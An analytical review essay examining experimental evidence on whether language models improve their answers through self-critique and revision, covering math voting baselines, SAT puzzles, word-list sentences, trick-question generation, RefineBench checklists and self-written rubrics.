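Mirzaei gave the methods no tests or answer key and counted the tokens each one generated. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The baseline was a vote. For each question, Mirzaei generated 16 independent solutions, repeatedly drew some of them at random and took the most common answer in each draw. Mirzaei varied the number of solutions drawn to measure how the vote's accuracy changed with the number of tokens generated, and could then compare each method with a vote that used as many tokens.

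Two of the seven methods involve no self-criticism. In one, the model solves the problem once, step by step. The other, Plan-and-Solve, prompts it to make a plan first. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. In Reflexion, it retries only if it judges its answer wrong, while in a forced version it always reflects and retries three times. In one of the remaining two methods, the model picks the best of eight of its own solutions. In the other, three copies of the model revise their answers after reading one another's. Mirzaei ran only four of the methods on the largest model.

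The table shows how many percentage points each method scored above or below the vote. Stars mark differences that remained significant after correcting for the number of methods tested in the same column.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
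| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Reflexion, forced | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best of eight, model picks | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |

No method reliably beat the vote, and in ten of the 36 comparisons the method did significantly worse. The small leads for ordinary Reflexion at 1.5 billion parameters are not evidence that reflection helps, because the model never triggered a retry and its score was that of a single solution. The 3-billion-parameter model did sometimes retry, stopping immediately on 77% of the GSM8K questions but only 31% of the MATH-500 questions.

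Self-Refine trailed voting mostly because it failed to raise accuracy, rather than because it lowered it. At 7 billion parameters, three rounds of criticism produced nearly five times as much text as a single solution but the same scores, 88.7% on GSM8K and 66.7% on MATH-500. Voting with the same number of tokens reached 92.3% and 73.0%. Self-Refine also matched the single solution's score in three of the other four settings. Forced Reflexion did lower accuracy, ending at 63.3% on MATH-500.

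The best-of-eight method allows a more direct test, because the model and a majority vote can choose from the same eight solutions. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model chose the right answer on 52.0% of questions, while the vote did so on 69.3%. At 7 billion parameters, the gap shrank to 2.0 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, too small to distinguish from chance, mainly because the larger model usually agreed with the majority. When they disagreed and one of them was right, it was the majority in 80% of cases on GSM8K and 67% on MATH-500, though these figures are based on very few questions.

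Some of the individual results are fragile. Only two of the ten significant deficits remain significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons. Mirzaei also cut off every reply at 1,024 tokens, which hurt single long solutions more than votes. On the 109 MATH-500 questions where every method produced a readable answer at 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine's deficit shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. The overall pattern is more persuasive than any single figure because Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best of eight fell below the vote in all 18 of their comparisons.

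The models are the larger limitation. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and even the 7-billion-parameter version is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. This experiment cannot rule out that a model better at judging its own work would gain more from the same loop.

### Large gains on logic puzzles

Stav and colleagues tested stronger models and found that unaided revision often helped. Their clearest case is satisfiability (SAT), a logic puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. A typical condition is "x1 is true, or x15 is true, or x19 is false", and one puzzle has 19 variables and 40 conditions. Finding a solution can take a lot of search, but checking one only requires going through the conditions one by one.

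| Model | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% |

The models rarely changed right answers to wrong ones. Mistral Large did so most often, in 2.1% of all its answers. It kept about 94% of its right answers and corrected half of its wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro corrected all seven of its errors and kept all of its right answers.

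Stav and colleagues didn't include a baseline that used the same number of tokens in another way, so they cannot say whether that would have helped more. A simple calculation gives a partial answer. If Mistral Large had made two independent attempts, each with its original chance of success, and a perfect checker had picked a correct answer whenever there was one, it would have scored at most 1 − (1 − 0.346)², or 57%. Revision raised its score to 65%. For the other four models, the same calculation gives a ceiling within three points of the actual result. Without a checker, a second independent attempt would have gained nothing on average. The models must therefore have been checking their answers fairly well, unless the extra reasoning alone made the second pass more likely to succeed.

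That is possible, because the revision prompt told the model to go through the conditions one by one and the first prompt did not. Stav and colleagues checked that revision prompts introduced no new task information, and the rules of the puzzle were the same in both prompts. Still, the first prompt might have produced some of the gain if it had included the same instruction to check each condition before answering.

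The gains were smaller and less consistent on the other tests. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so its score rose by only about one point. DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, but random guessing would score 20% on questions with five options, so a model that starts below that level can improve just by changing its answers.

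To find out where revision helps, Stav and colleagues divided another benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, into its 23 types of task. Two model judges rated how easy it was to check an answer of each type, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision. Film recommendation, rated among the hardest to check, lost 4.3 points, while puzzles about who is lying gained 13.4. But the relation is loose. "Zebra puzzles", where the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a middling rating for checkability. They were rated as requiring the most reasoning, and the reasoning ratings also correlated with the gains, at 0.54. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the correlation between checkability and gain was only 0.13.

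Word games come closer to open-ended work. In Codenames, the model sees six words and must give a one-word clue that leads a partner to three of them and away from the other three, which are decoys. In one game the targets were *singer*, *long* and *tattoo*, and the decoys were *whiteboard*, *rope* and *sole*. Many clues could work, and the model can't check a clue without knowing how its partner will interpret it. Four of the five models scored higher after reviewing their clues, although only the gains of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant. The fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaced about 99% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89 points. Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved from 1.20 to 1.29, so frequent replacement doesn't always lower scores.

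In Wordle, where players guess a hidden word from letter-by-letter hints, Flash Lite's score tripled, from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smaller differences in that game are less reliable. Mistral Large changed almost none of its guesses, yet its score fell from 0.018 to 0.003, which must be variation between runs.

### Closed-ended or easy to check?

Reflection can also fail on closed-ended tasks, so the results don't divide neatly between those and open-ended ones. The benchmark presents film recommendation as a multiple-choice task with one right answer, and revision made performance worse. The models Huang and colleagues tested also scored lower on school arithmetic when they reflected without an answer key. Researchers can score these tasks because each question has one right answer, but that doesn't give the model a way to recognise it.

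Ease of checking is a better dividing line, provided the check is easy for the model in question. Graph colouring and SAT both have a simple mechanical check, yet GPT-4 failed at graph colouring while newer models succeeded at SAT. The difference may come from the models, the puzzles, or the SAT prompt, which spelled out the check, and nobody has run the comparison that would separate these explanations. The zebra puzzle results suggest that a second pass can also help just by giving the model more room to reason.

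Open-ended tasks vary in how mechanically a model can check its output. Looking for missing words in a paragraph is almost as mechanical as checking a list of logical conditions, although Huang and colleagues attribute Self-Refine's gain on that task to a vague first prompt. Judging whether a letter strikes the right tone is more like choosing a Codenames clue, because it depends on how someone else will take it.

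The alternative to reflection is also weaker for such a letter. Voting requires matching answers, and two independently written letters almost never match. Someone who uses the tokens for eight new drafts instead still has to choose one, either at random or by judging them. Mirzaei concedes that self-criticism may well beat a random pick.

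## Reflection when writing under explicit rules

Explicit rules, such as including a required word or not copying a known riddle, are easy to check. They let researchers measure the effect of revision on tasks like letter writing, which have many acceptable outputs and no answer key. But the measurement is meaningful only if the model knew the rules when it wrote its first draft.

### Thirty words in one sentence

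In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave three OpenAI models lists of 20 to 30 everyday words and asked them to write a coherent sentence from each list. The score was the share of listed words that appeared. After each draft, the model looked for missing words and rewrote the sentence, for up to four rounds.

| Model | First draft | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28.0% | 37.0% |
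| ChatGPT | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 45.0% |

Averaged over the three models, the score rose from 29.0% to 40.3% after one round, 46.7% after two and 49.7% after three. These were among the larger gains in the study. Madaan and colleagues think a long list of words gives a model many chances to miss one, and that later rounds let it add the missing words.

GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models, but its first score was the lowest, on a task that mostly consists of copying words from a list. This suggests that the prompt, rather than a lack of ability, limited its drafts. The prompt showed ten examples of a word list followed by a sentence, then gave the long list and left the model to continue the pattern. The two examples that Huang and colleagues reprint have five words each. The prompt had no clear instruction to use every word. In the draft they reprint, the model was given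 30 words and wrote one sentence about a toddler in a vest and snow boots who pulls a piece of plaster off a wall. The sentence uses 16 of the words and omits "priest", "piano" and "cupcake", among others.

Huang and colleagues reran the task on a later version of ChatGPT. They then added one line to the first prompt: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts."

| First prompt | First draft | After the loop |
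|---|---|---|
| Original, as first reported | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Original, rerun | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| With the added line | 81.8% | 75.1% |

A single call with the added line scored more than 20 points higher than seven calls without it. Running the loop on the better drafts then lowered coverage from 81.8% to 75.1%, so the rewrites must have dropped at least 8% of the required words already there, and more if they also added new ones.

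This is a strong reply, but the new line both asks for all the words and asks for a paragraph where the old task asked for a sentence. Thirty unrelated words fit much more easily into a paragraph. The one that Huang and colleagues print uses 29 of the 30 (only "rest" is missing) and is eleven sentences long. Some of the jump from 53.0% to 81.8% may therefore come from length. Format may also partly explain the later drop, since the feedback prompt still asked which words were missing from "the sentence" and may have led the model to shorten its paragraph. An experiment that changed only one of the two instructions would settle this. For now, the loop's original gain is real, but it most likely came from a requirement that the model first learned about during revision.

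Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, repeated the Self-Refine experiment and found that the model often ignored its own feedback and simply extended the previous sentence, yet its score kept rising from round to round. The additions must have included some of the listed words, and the score counts only those words, with no penalty for a sentence that has become unreadable. When Jiang and colleagues had the model choose between a revised sentence and the earlier version, it preferred the revision 54.7% of the time, slightly above chance.

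A natural control would be to ask for a longer sentence without any critique. Madaan and colleagues compared their loop with versions that used vague feedback or none, but on three other tasks, so it remains unclear how much the feedback contributed to the word-list results, even under the original prompt.

### Writing trick questions

Missing words are among the easiest things to check for. The rules in the trick-question experiment by Weatherhead and colleagues take more thought. A new item for the Cognitive Reflection Test must tempt people into a wrong answer, as the bat-and-ball question does, and must not copy a published item.

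Eight models each wrote four items in each of eight sessions, for a total of 256 items over 64 sessions. The models were GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude 3.7 from Anthropic, two Llama models from Meta, and DeepSeek's reasoning model. In half the sessions the model had to invent its items, and in the other half it had to find existing trick questions that were not part of the test. The system prompt described every model as an expert in designing such tests, and some versions of the task prompt added examples, more detail or practical constraints.

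Three model judges (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) compared each item with a list of published ones. They assessed whether it was clear, had a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and was new in the sense the task required. They also rated the arithmetic, algebra and spatial reasoning it needed, and rejected items that were too complex. An item failed if any judge objected on any criterion. If each judge wrongly rejected 10% of sound items, independently of the others, 27% of sound items would fail.

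All three judges were also among the models tested. The scores show no obvious sign of favouritism, since o4-mini and Gemini tied for the highest first-attempt score (28.1%) but GPT-4.1 had the second lowest (18.8%).

After the first attempt, the model explained why each failed item had failed and wrote itself advice. It then replaced the failed items in four separate retries. Three of the retry prompts each included a different part of this reflection: keywords, an explanation of the failure, or step-by-step instructions. The fourth included only the request to replace the items.

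### How much of the gain is luck?

Scores rose on both tasks, but far more for finding questions than for inventing them. The scores after revision are averages over the four retries.

| Task | Valid at first | Valid after revision | Failed items recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing | 17.2% | 28.1% | 13% |
| Finding | 28.9% | 60.2% | 44% |

Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains come largely from chance: the models get another go, and now and then a valid item turns up. The rise in the score can't settle the matter, because the models retried only flagged failures and so could not lose points. A better test is to compare how often a flagged item recovered with how often a first attempt succeeded. Weatherhead and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their table contains what it needs. The last column above is a calculation from their figures:

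recovery rate = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

For inventing, this is 0.109 / 0.828, or 13%. For finding, it is 0.313 / 0.711, or 44%.

When inventing, the models succeeded slightly less often on flagged items than on first attempts (13% against 17%). Of 106 failed items, they corrected an average of 14 per retry, while fresh attempts at the original success rate would have corrected 18. A difference of four items could easily be due to chance, so the results show no clear benefit from the flags and advice. This resembles the multiple-choice result of Tao and colleagues, where some models corrected fewer flagged answers than they would have by guessing.

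When finding, the models succeeded on 44% of flagged items, compared with 29% of first attempts. Each retry fixed about 40 of 91 failures, whereas fresh attempts would have fixed 26. Luck could account for about two thirds of those fixes, so "largely" is defensible even here, but the other third needs a different explanation.

In both comparisons, failures come disproportionately from sessions where success was already unlikely, perhaps because the model was weak or the prompt unhelpful. A fresh attempt at those items would therefore succeed less often than 17% or 29% of the time. Adjusting for this would shrink the deficit in inventing and enlarge the surplus in finding.

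The correction is probably small, judging by how much the first scores varied. Within a given model, the standard deviation between sessions was about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Luck alone would produce that much variation if each score came from four independent items with a 23% chance of success each (the average over both tasks). So there is little sign that some sessions were much harder than others, though 64 sessions are too few to rule out moderate differences.

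I think the most plausible reason revision works for finding questions but not for inventing them is that the failure flag is more useful for finding them.

A model looking for existing riddles chooses from the limited stock it can recall. Its most common faults were picking a riddle from the test itself or a close variation of one. Once the failure is identified, the model can drop that riddle and choose another. A model inventing new riddles has no such stock. Weatherhead and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that outside signals help when they narrow the range of possible answers.

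### What the advice added to a plain retry

The flag may explain the surplus in finding, but the advice could have contributed too. The plain retry separates them, because it has the same flags and no advice. Each of the 197 failed items went through four retries, 788 in all, and the published failure counts imply these outcomes:

| Retry with | Valid | Same kind of fault | Different fault |
|---|---|---|---|
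| Nothing further | 54 | 127 | 16 |
| Keywords | 51 | 122 | 24 |
| Instructions | 47 | 127 | 23 |
| Explanation | 69 | 108 | 20 |

Keywords and instructions did no better than a plain request to try again. The explanation rescued 15 more items than the plain request, or about one more for every four sessions. Weatherhead and colleagues report that its lead over the other three styles remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When models were considered individually, six of the eight showed no significant difference.

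This is the experiment's best evidence of an effect beyond chance. The model wrote the explanation itself, knowing only that the item had failed, and 35% of failed items recovered with it, compared with 27% without any advice. Because the comparison between styles was exploratory and one of four came out ahead, it is worth repeating before anyone builds on it.

The contrast with closed-ended tasks is smaller than it appears. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that Renze and Guven found clearer benefits from detailed reflection on multiple-choice questions. But the models in that study had seen the right answer when they wrote their reflections. The trick-question experiment had no right answer to leak, so we would expect weaker advice even if the models were equally good at reflecting on both tasks.

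### The same mistake twice

Weatherhead and colleagues found that 85.4% of failed retries had the same kind of fault as before, which they take as a sign that the models do not use their own criticism. A model that has just identified an item as a copy should at least avoid copying again.

The 85.4% repeat rate covers only the 567 retries that failed, so it leaves out every successful repair. A model that fixed 99 faults out of 100 and repeated the last one would have a repeat rate of 100%. Of all 788 retries, about 61% repeated the fault, 28% produced a valid item and 11% failed in a new way. That is still a poor record, but it is better than if 85.4% of all retries had repeated the fault.

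Many repeats would also occur by chance, because a few kinds of fault account for most failures. To estimate how many, Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the fault labels among failed retries 10,000 times, within each combination of task and retry style. The shuffled labels matched the original fault 74.7% of the time. The observed rate is 10.7 points higher, a difference of about 60 retries.

Even that excess may come from differences between models rather than a failure of reflection, because the shuffling mixed the labels of all eight. If one model tends to copy published items and another tends to write items with too much algebra, two unrelated attempts by the same model would match more often than the shuffled labels do, with or without a critique in between. The plain retry is a better comparison. Failed plain retries repeated the earlier fault 88.8% of the time, compared with 84%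 to 85% for failed retries after the three kinds of advice. If anything, the advice made repetition slightly rarer, although the differences between styles were not statistically reliable.

The main table lists only 120 first-round failures with an assigned category, 97 of which led to a repeat. Four retries of 120 items could produce at most 480 repeats, but the count behind the 85.4% is 484. The table and the percentage therefore can't describe the same set of items, and the paper doesn't explain how they relate.

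While looking for existing riddles, o4-mini considered the one about a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day: if it takes 48 days to cover a lake, how long does it take to cover half? (The tempting answer is 24 and the right one is 47.) The model reasoned that the riddle was widely shared and not part of the test, but it is one of the test's best-known items. After the item failed, the model defended the same choice and resubmitted it. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the original items when asked. The model therefore probably had the information it needed to catch the fault but didn't use it in its first reasoning or its reflection.

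That is a failure of detection, and it shows that an explicit rule can still be hard to apply. The logic puzzles that Stav and colleagues used give a model everything it needs for the check, but to check that a riddle is new, a model has to remember the right list at the right moment.

Another of their arguments is weaker. Sessions with more failed items to retry tended to improve more, which Weatherhead and colleagues interpret as a sign of second-chance sampling. But a model that skilfully repaired half of its faults would also improve more in sessions where it had more faults to repair.

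### How far to trust the labels

All of these figures depend on the three model judges. To check the judges, two graduate students labelled a fifth of the items. Before discussing their differences, the students agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed with the students' final labels at 0.54, about as well as the students had agreed with each other. This supports using the judges, but it also shows that the rules leave considerable room for interpretation.

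Most of the disagreements were about how to distinguish kinds of fault, which affects the repeat rate most directly. Random labelling errors would hide some true repeats, but a consistent bias would add false ones. For example, a judge inclined to see every puzzle with two prices as a copy of the bat-and-ball question would record the same fault twice even if the second puzzle were quite different.

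Errors about whether an item is valid have a more predictable effect. When the judges wrongly fail an item, the first score drops, and a retry can at best restore the lost point, which then looks like a gain from revision. When they wrongly pass an item on the first attempt, it is never retried, so the error inflates both scores.

The study's claim about reasoning models is not usable because its text contradicts its own table. The text reports an average gain of 3.6 points for the five models sold for their reasoning and 11.1 points for the other three, and concludes that reasoning models have no advantage and perhaps a small disadvantage. The table of scores for each model gives an average gain of about 21.6 points for both groups, and only the table fits the overall results. Even the equal gains in the table are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because the groups contain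 only five and three models.

### Rules and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the trick-question experiment with models newer than the original eight, which all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Work from 2026 covers related tasks.

*CCTU* (2026) tests how well models call software tools while obeying explicit constraints. When a model breaks a constraint, a checking program describes the violation in detail, and the model tries again. Even with this feedback, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, corrected only 65.36% of its errors. All the other models corrected less than 60%, and o3, which also took part in the trick-question experiment, corrected only 18.57%. Extended reasoning helped some models and made others worse, apparently because it reinforced a mistaken approach. These results are for tool calls rather than writing, and a detailed description is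 a much stronger signal than a failure flag. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) examines the same difficulty in text, where models get exact feedback on rules such as length and must repair the violations.

Without a checking program, a model has to notice its own rule violations. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models stated engineering constraints correctly in their plans, then broke them in their code, and that they overestimated their compliance when asked about it. This is a particular problem for unaided revision, because a model that wrongly concludes its draft obeys every rule will find nothing to fix.

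Training might make models better at checking. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note that open reasoning models follow instructions about how to reason in fewer than a quarter of cases on one benchmark. A model told to check each rule before answering may therefore not do so. In their method, an editing program or model finds the first place where the reasoning departs from the instruction and replaces a few characters or words there. The model being trained learns only from those replacements.

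They tested this on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, using instructions about, for example, the language, format or length of its reasoning. The model followed 13% of the instructions before training and 97% after training with a version of the method that kept correcting its latest mistakes. On kinds of instruction absent from training, that version raised compliance from 2% to only 34%, while a version that used a fixed set of corrections reached 68%. These instructions apply to the reasoning and not the finished text, so the result does not show that the model's revisions improve. The gain also comes from changing the model's parameters, which an ordinary reflection loop does not change.

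Automatic checkers make mistakes even on mechanical rules. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) audits 55,962 failures reported by 30 automatic rule checkers and finds that about one in ten was a discrepancy in the checking. One rule requires a lipogram, a text that avoids a certain letter. Some models wrote a correct lipogram but added a note about it, and the checker found the forbidden letter in the note. Such notes alone caused 78% of the lipogram failures reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Reflection loops are especially prone to this error because models often add a remark about what they changed, and a checker that treats the remark as part of the text can fail a successful revision.

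## Finding what is wrong in a free-form answer

A law essay can follow every instruction and still miss the main legal issue. A model can find that fault on its own only if it knows what a good answer contains and notices that its draft lacks part of it. Checklist experiments can partly separate these two abilities, because researchers can tell the model what a good answer contains and leave it to check the draft.

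### A thousand problems with checklists

The 1,000 problems in *RefineBench* include essay questions from South Korean universities and the California bar exam, statistics problems from Stanford, and items from Humanity's Last Exam. About a third are in law, the humanities or social science, and these come closest to open-ended writing. Nearly half are in mathematics or statistics.

Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers then edited it. Experts with doctorates accepted 96.1% of a sample of 854 items. GPT-4.1 judges which items a response satisfies, and it agreed with human judgements 90% of the time. The main score is strict, so an answer that satisfies nine of ten items fails.

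The researchers tested 34 models over five rounds, with a first answer and up to four revisions. In the unaided condition, they prompted the model to keep refining its answer or declare that nothing was left to refine, without asking for a written critique. In the guided condition, the prompt listed the items the previous answer had failed, rephrased as instructions.

| Model | First answer | Unaided, round five | Failed items named, round five |
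|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without help, no model gained more than 2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 18 more complete answers out of 1,000, but the share of individual items it satisfied fell from 72.5% to 71.4%. Its revisions must have completed some nearly right answers while losing items in others. Training for reasoning made a small difference. The reasoning version of one Qwen3 model gained 1.4 points, while the ordinary version lost 1.6.

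The guided scores show that most of these models could repair the faults once told what they were, although the smallest often could not. If the judge, GPT-4.1, wrongly failed one item in ten, a perfect answer to a ten-item problem would pass only 35% of the time. Scores above 90% therefore mean that it is more lenient than that, at least towards answers that follow the checklist's wording.

GPT-5's first answers satisfied fewer items than those of Claude Opus 4.1 (53.4% against 64.5%), yet more of its answers were complete. One possible cause is the limit of 10,000 tokens per reply. If some replies were cut off, they would have failed nearly every item. Finishing them on a second try might also explain why the share of items GPT-5 satisfied rose by 5.2 percentage points after unaided revision.

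### Stopping early, and an exception in law

On average, most models declared themselves finished around the third or fourth round. Even the best model left more than two thirds of its answers incomplete, so the models were failing to detect what was missing when they made these declarations. Continuing longer would probably not have helped much, because the models that continued longest tended to score lower. But this is a correlation between models, and weak models may have had more reasons to continue.

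DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% less reasoning after its first answer. On a probability puzzle about throwing balls into boxes, it first tried several approaches. By the third round, it only checked that its previous solution was consistent, and concluded that the solution needed no substantive change. A model that checks a solution by repeating the same reasoning is unlikely to find a wrong assumption at the start.

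Unaided revision did better in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, or about 11 and 7 additional complete answers out of 142 problems. GPT-5 improved little in law but more in mathematics and statistics. With so many combinations of model and field, one or two gains of this size could be luck. If the gains are real, perhaps it is because bar exam essays follow a familiar format and the questions are public, so a model may already be able to predict fairly well what graders look for.

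### What the checklist gives away

*RefineBench* tested why unaided revision fails by giving two models the whole checklist without saying which items their answers had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% with the checklist and 31.3% unaided. The paper concludes that models can refine their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing.

That conclusion reasonably describes what happened, but it combines two explanations. The checklist may help a model find faults it could in principle have recognised on its own, or it may give the model its first information about the grading criteria. The results after each round help separate these explanations.

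| Model and round | Unaided | Whole checklist, no verdicts | Failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after one revision | 30.7% | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after four | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after one revision | 4.8% | 45.0% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after four | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

After one revision, the bare checklist raised Gemini's score 40 points above unaided revision. Naming the failed items instead added less than 6 points more. For Llama, the bare checklist did slightly better than naming the failures, perhaps because it also listed the items the model had already satisfied. Most of the immediate benefit therefore came from supplying the standard. If the models had already had the standard and only overlooked their faults, naming the failures should have made a much larger difference.

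A model with the whole checklist can improve its answer without detecting a fault, by writing a new one that covers every item. Later rounds are a better test of detection, because the model has already tried to satisfy the list. With only the checklist, both models improved little after their first revision. When told which items they had failed, they kept improving and finished 19 and 22 points ahead. The models could therefore repair many of the remaining faults but had not noticed them, even with the checklist.

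Some checklists also contain part of the solution. In one ecology problem, the model must pick the three correct descriptions of animal mimicry and camouflage out of eight, and a checklist item gives the answer as 1, 4 and 8. A checklist for a chemistry problem lists the functional groups the model should infer from the reactions. As outside signals, such items are closer to the right answer than to a list of criteria, so the jump to 75.8% overstates what a list of general criteria would achieve.

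The researchers did not report a run in which the model saw the checklist before writing its first answer. That comparison would show how much of the gain depends on revision, as the same comparison did for the word-list task.

In another condition, the models could receive feedback on only half of each checklist. They fixed most of the faults the feedback covered but still struggled with the rest. This is evidence that rewriting alone didn't produce the large gains seen with guided feedback, since each rewrite was a chance to improve both halves. It also suggests that pointing out some of a draft's faults does not prompt a model to find the others.

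### Checklists that models write themselves

Writing their own checklist first should help models if they fail because they do not consider what a good answer needs. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a typical procedure, used there as a baseline for judging answers. The model reads only the request, outlines what a strong answer must cover and how an answer is likely to fail, and turns this outline into four to seven yes-or-no questions. A reflection loop could use the same questions to revise a draft.

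The closest test of this idea is in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), which starts with 254 answers that a small Llama model gave to medical questions. A larger Llama model reviewed each answer and wrote a plan of edits, and the small model carried them out. The conditions differed only in which list of criteria the reviewer used, if any. A separate model then scored the answers against criteria written by physicians.

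| What guided the review | Physicians' criteria covered by the list | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| No list | – | 5.5 points |
| List written by GPT-4o | 40.8% | 6.7 points |
| List built from web searches | 50.2% | 9.2 points |
| Physicians' own list | All | 15.2 points |

A list of criteria from GPT-4o added only 1.2 points to the gain from criticism without a list, while the physicians' list added 9.7. Lists that covered more of the physicians' criteria led to larger gains, as one would expect if the criticism had lacked a standard for judging answers. But the physicians' list had an unfair advantage because the judge also used it to score the results.

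GPT-4o's list is also not self-written, because the reviewer was a Llama model. When the reviewer wrote criteria directly from the question, they covered only 6.3% of the physicians' criteria. The experiment did not include revision with those criteria, but they would probably have added little. Revision without a list was not strictly unaided either, because the reviewer was a larger model than the writer. Without a plain rewrite for comparison, even the 5.5 points might come partly from having another chance to add useful information.

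More capable models also write incomplete standards. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked model judges to choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. The judges had no list of standards, a list they had written themselves, or one that people had written from the request alone.

| Judge | No list | Its own list | Human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
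| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The scores are so low because the researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. On ordinary pairs, the gap between using the model's own criteria and using human ones would probably be smaller. The judges also compared finished answers rather than revising them. Still, GPT-5.1 gained only 3 points from its own criteria, compared with 31 from human ones.

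One request in the benchmark reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. Under the human list, an answer must point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model's list only checks whether the calculation is correct given whatever the answer assumes. Using the model's list, the judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3% to one that asked for the missing information. A model that revised a draft with this list could check the arithmetic perfectly and still not notice that the draft should have asked for the rate.

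For five methods that Zhang and colleagues examined, the generated lists recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Most items on those lists matched no human criterion. The human lists led to far better choices, so the differences were not just a matter of taste. Still, an unmatched item is not necessarily bad, since two sensible people might write different lists.

Repeatedly refining the criteria didn't help either. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 45.7% over the refinement steps, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 58.0% to 58.6%, then fell to 58.2%. A model that leaves out an important criterion doesn't seem to find it by reviewing its list again.

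Even with human-written lists, the judges made mistakes. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the list required, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. A reflection loop could fail the same way, by identifying a serious fault and then treating it as less important than good style.

*RubricRAG* (2026) found that the criteria models wrote for health and research questions matched expert criteria poorly, but matched better when the models saw criteria for similar questions. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses a small model dedicated to writing criteria, and reports that revising drafts with those criteria raised scores on a writing benchmark. Both approaches give the writing model an outside signal, so they are promising ways to improve a critique-and-revise loop but not evidence that unaided revision works.

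On closed-ended tasks, self-written checklists can do serious harm. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, tested Self-TICK, a method in which a model writes yes-or-no questions about a task and uses the unsatisfied ones as feedback. Average accuracy on puzzles and competition mathematics fell for all four models:

- GPT-4o mini fell from 30% to 27%.
- GPT-4o fell from 34% to 32%.
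- o3-mini fell from 73% to 49%.
- DeepSeek-R1 fell from 69% to 45%.

The largest drops should be interpreted with some caution. On the Game of 24, o3-mini went from 86.7% to zero, which looks more like a problem with the prompt or the answer format than a failure of judgement. On the other tasks, o3-mini's average fell from about 70% to 61%. These results are also for a competing method that Wan and colleagues ran as a baseline for their own.

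One proposed method has the model write out the problem's variables, rules and general structure, then solve it again, instead of criticising its answer. Average accuracy rose for all four models, from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o mini and from 73% to 78% for o3-mini. This suggests that restating a task can be more useful than criticising an answer. The benefit may not carry over to essays, because the question often doesn't state what makes an essay good, whereas a puzzle's question contains all its rules.

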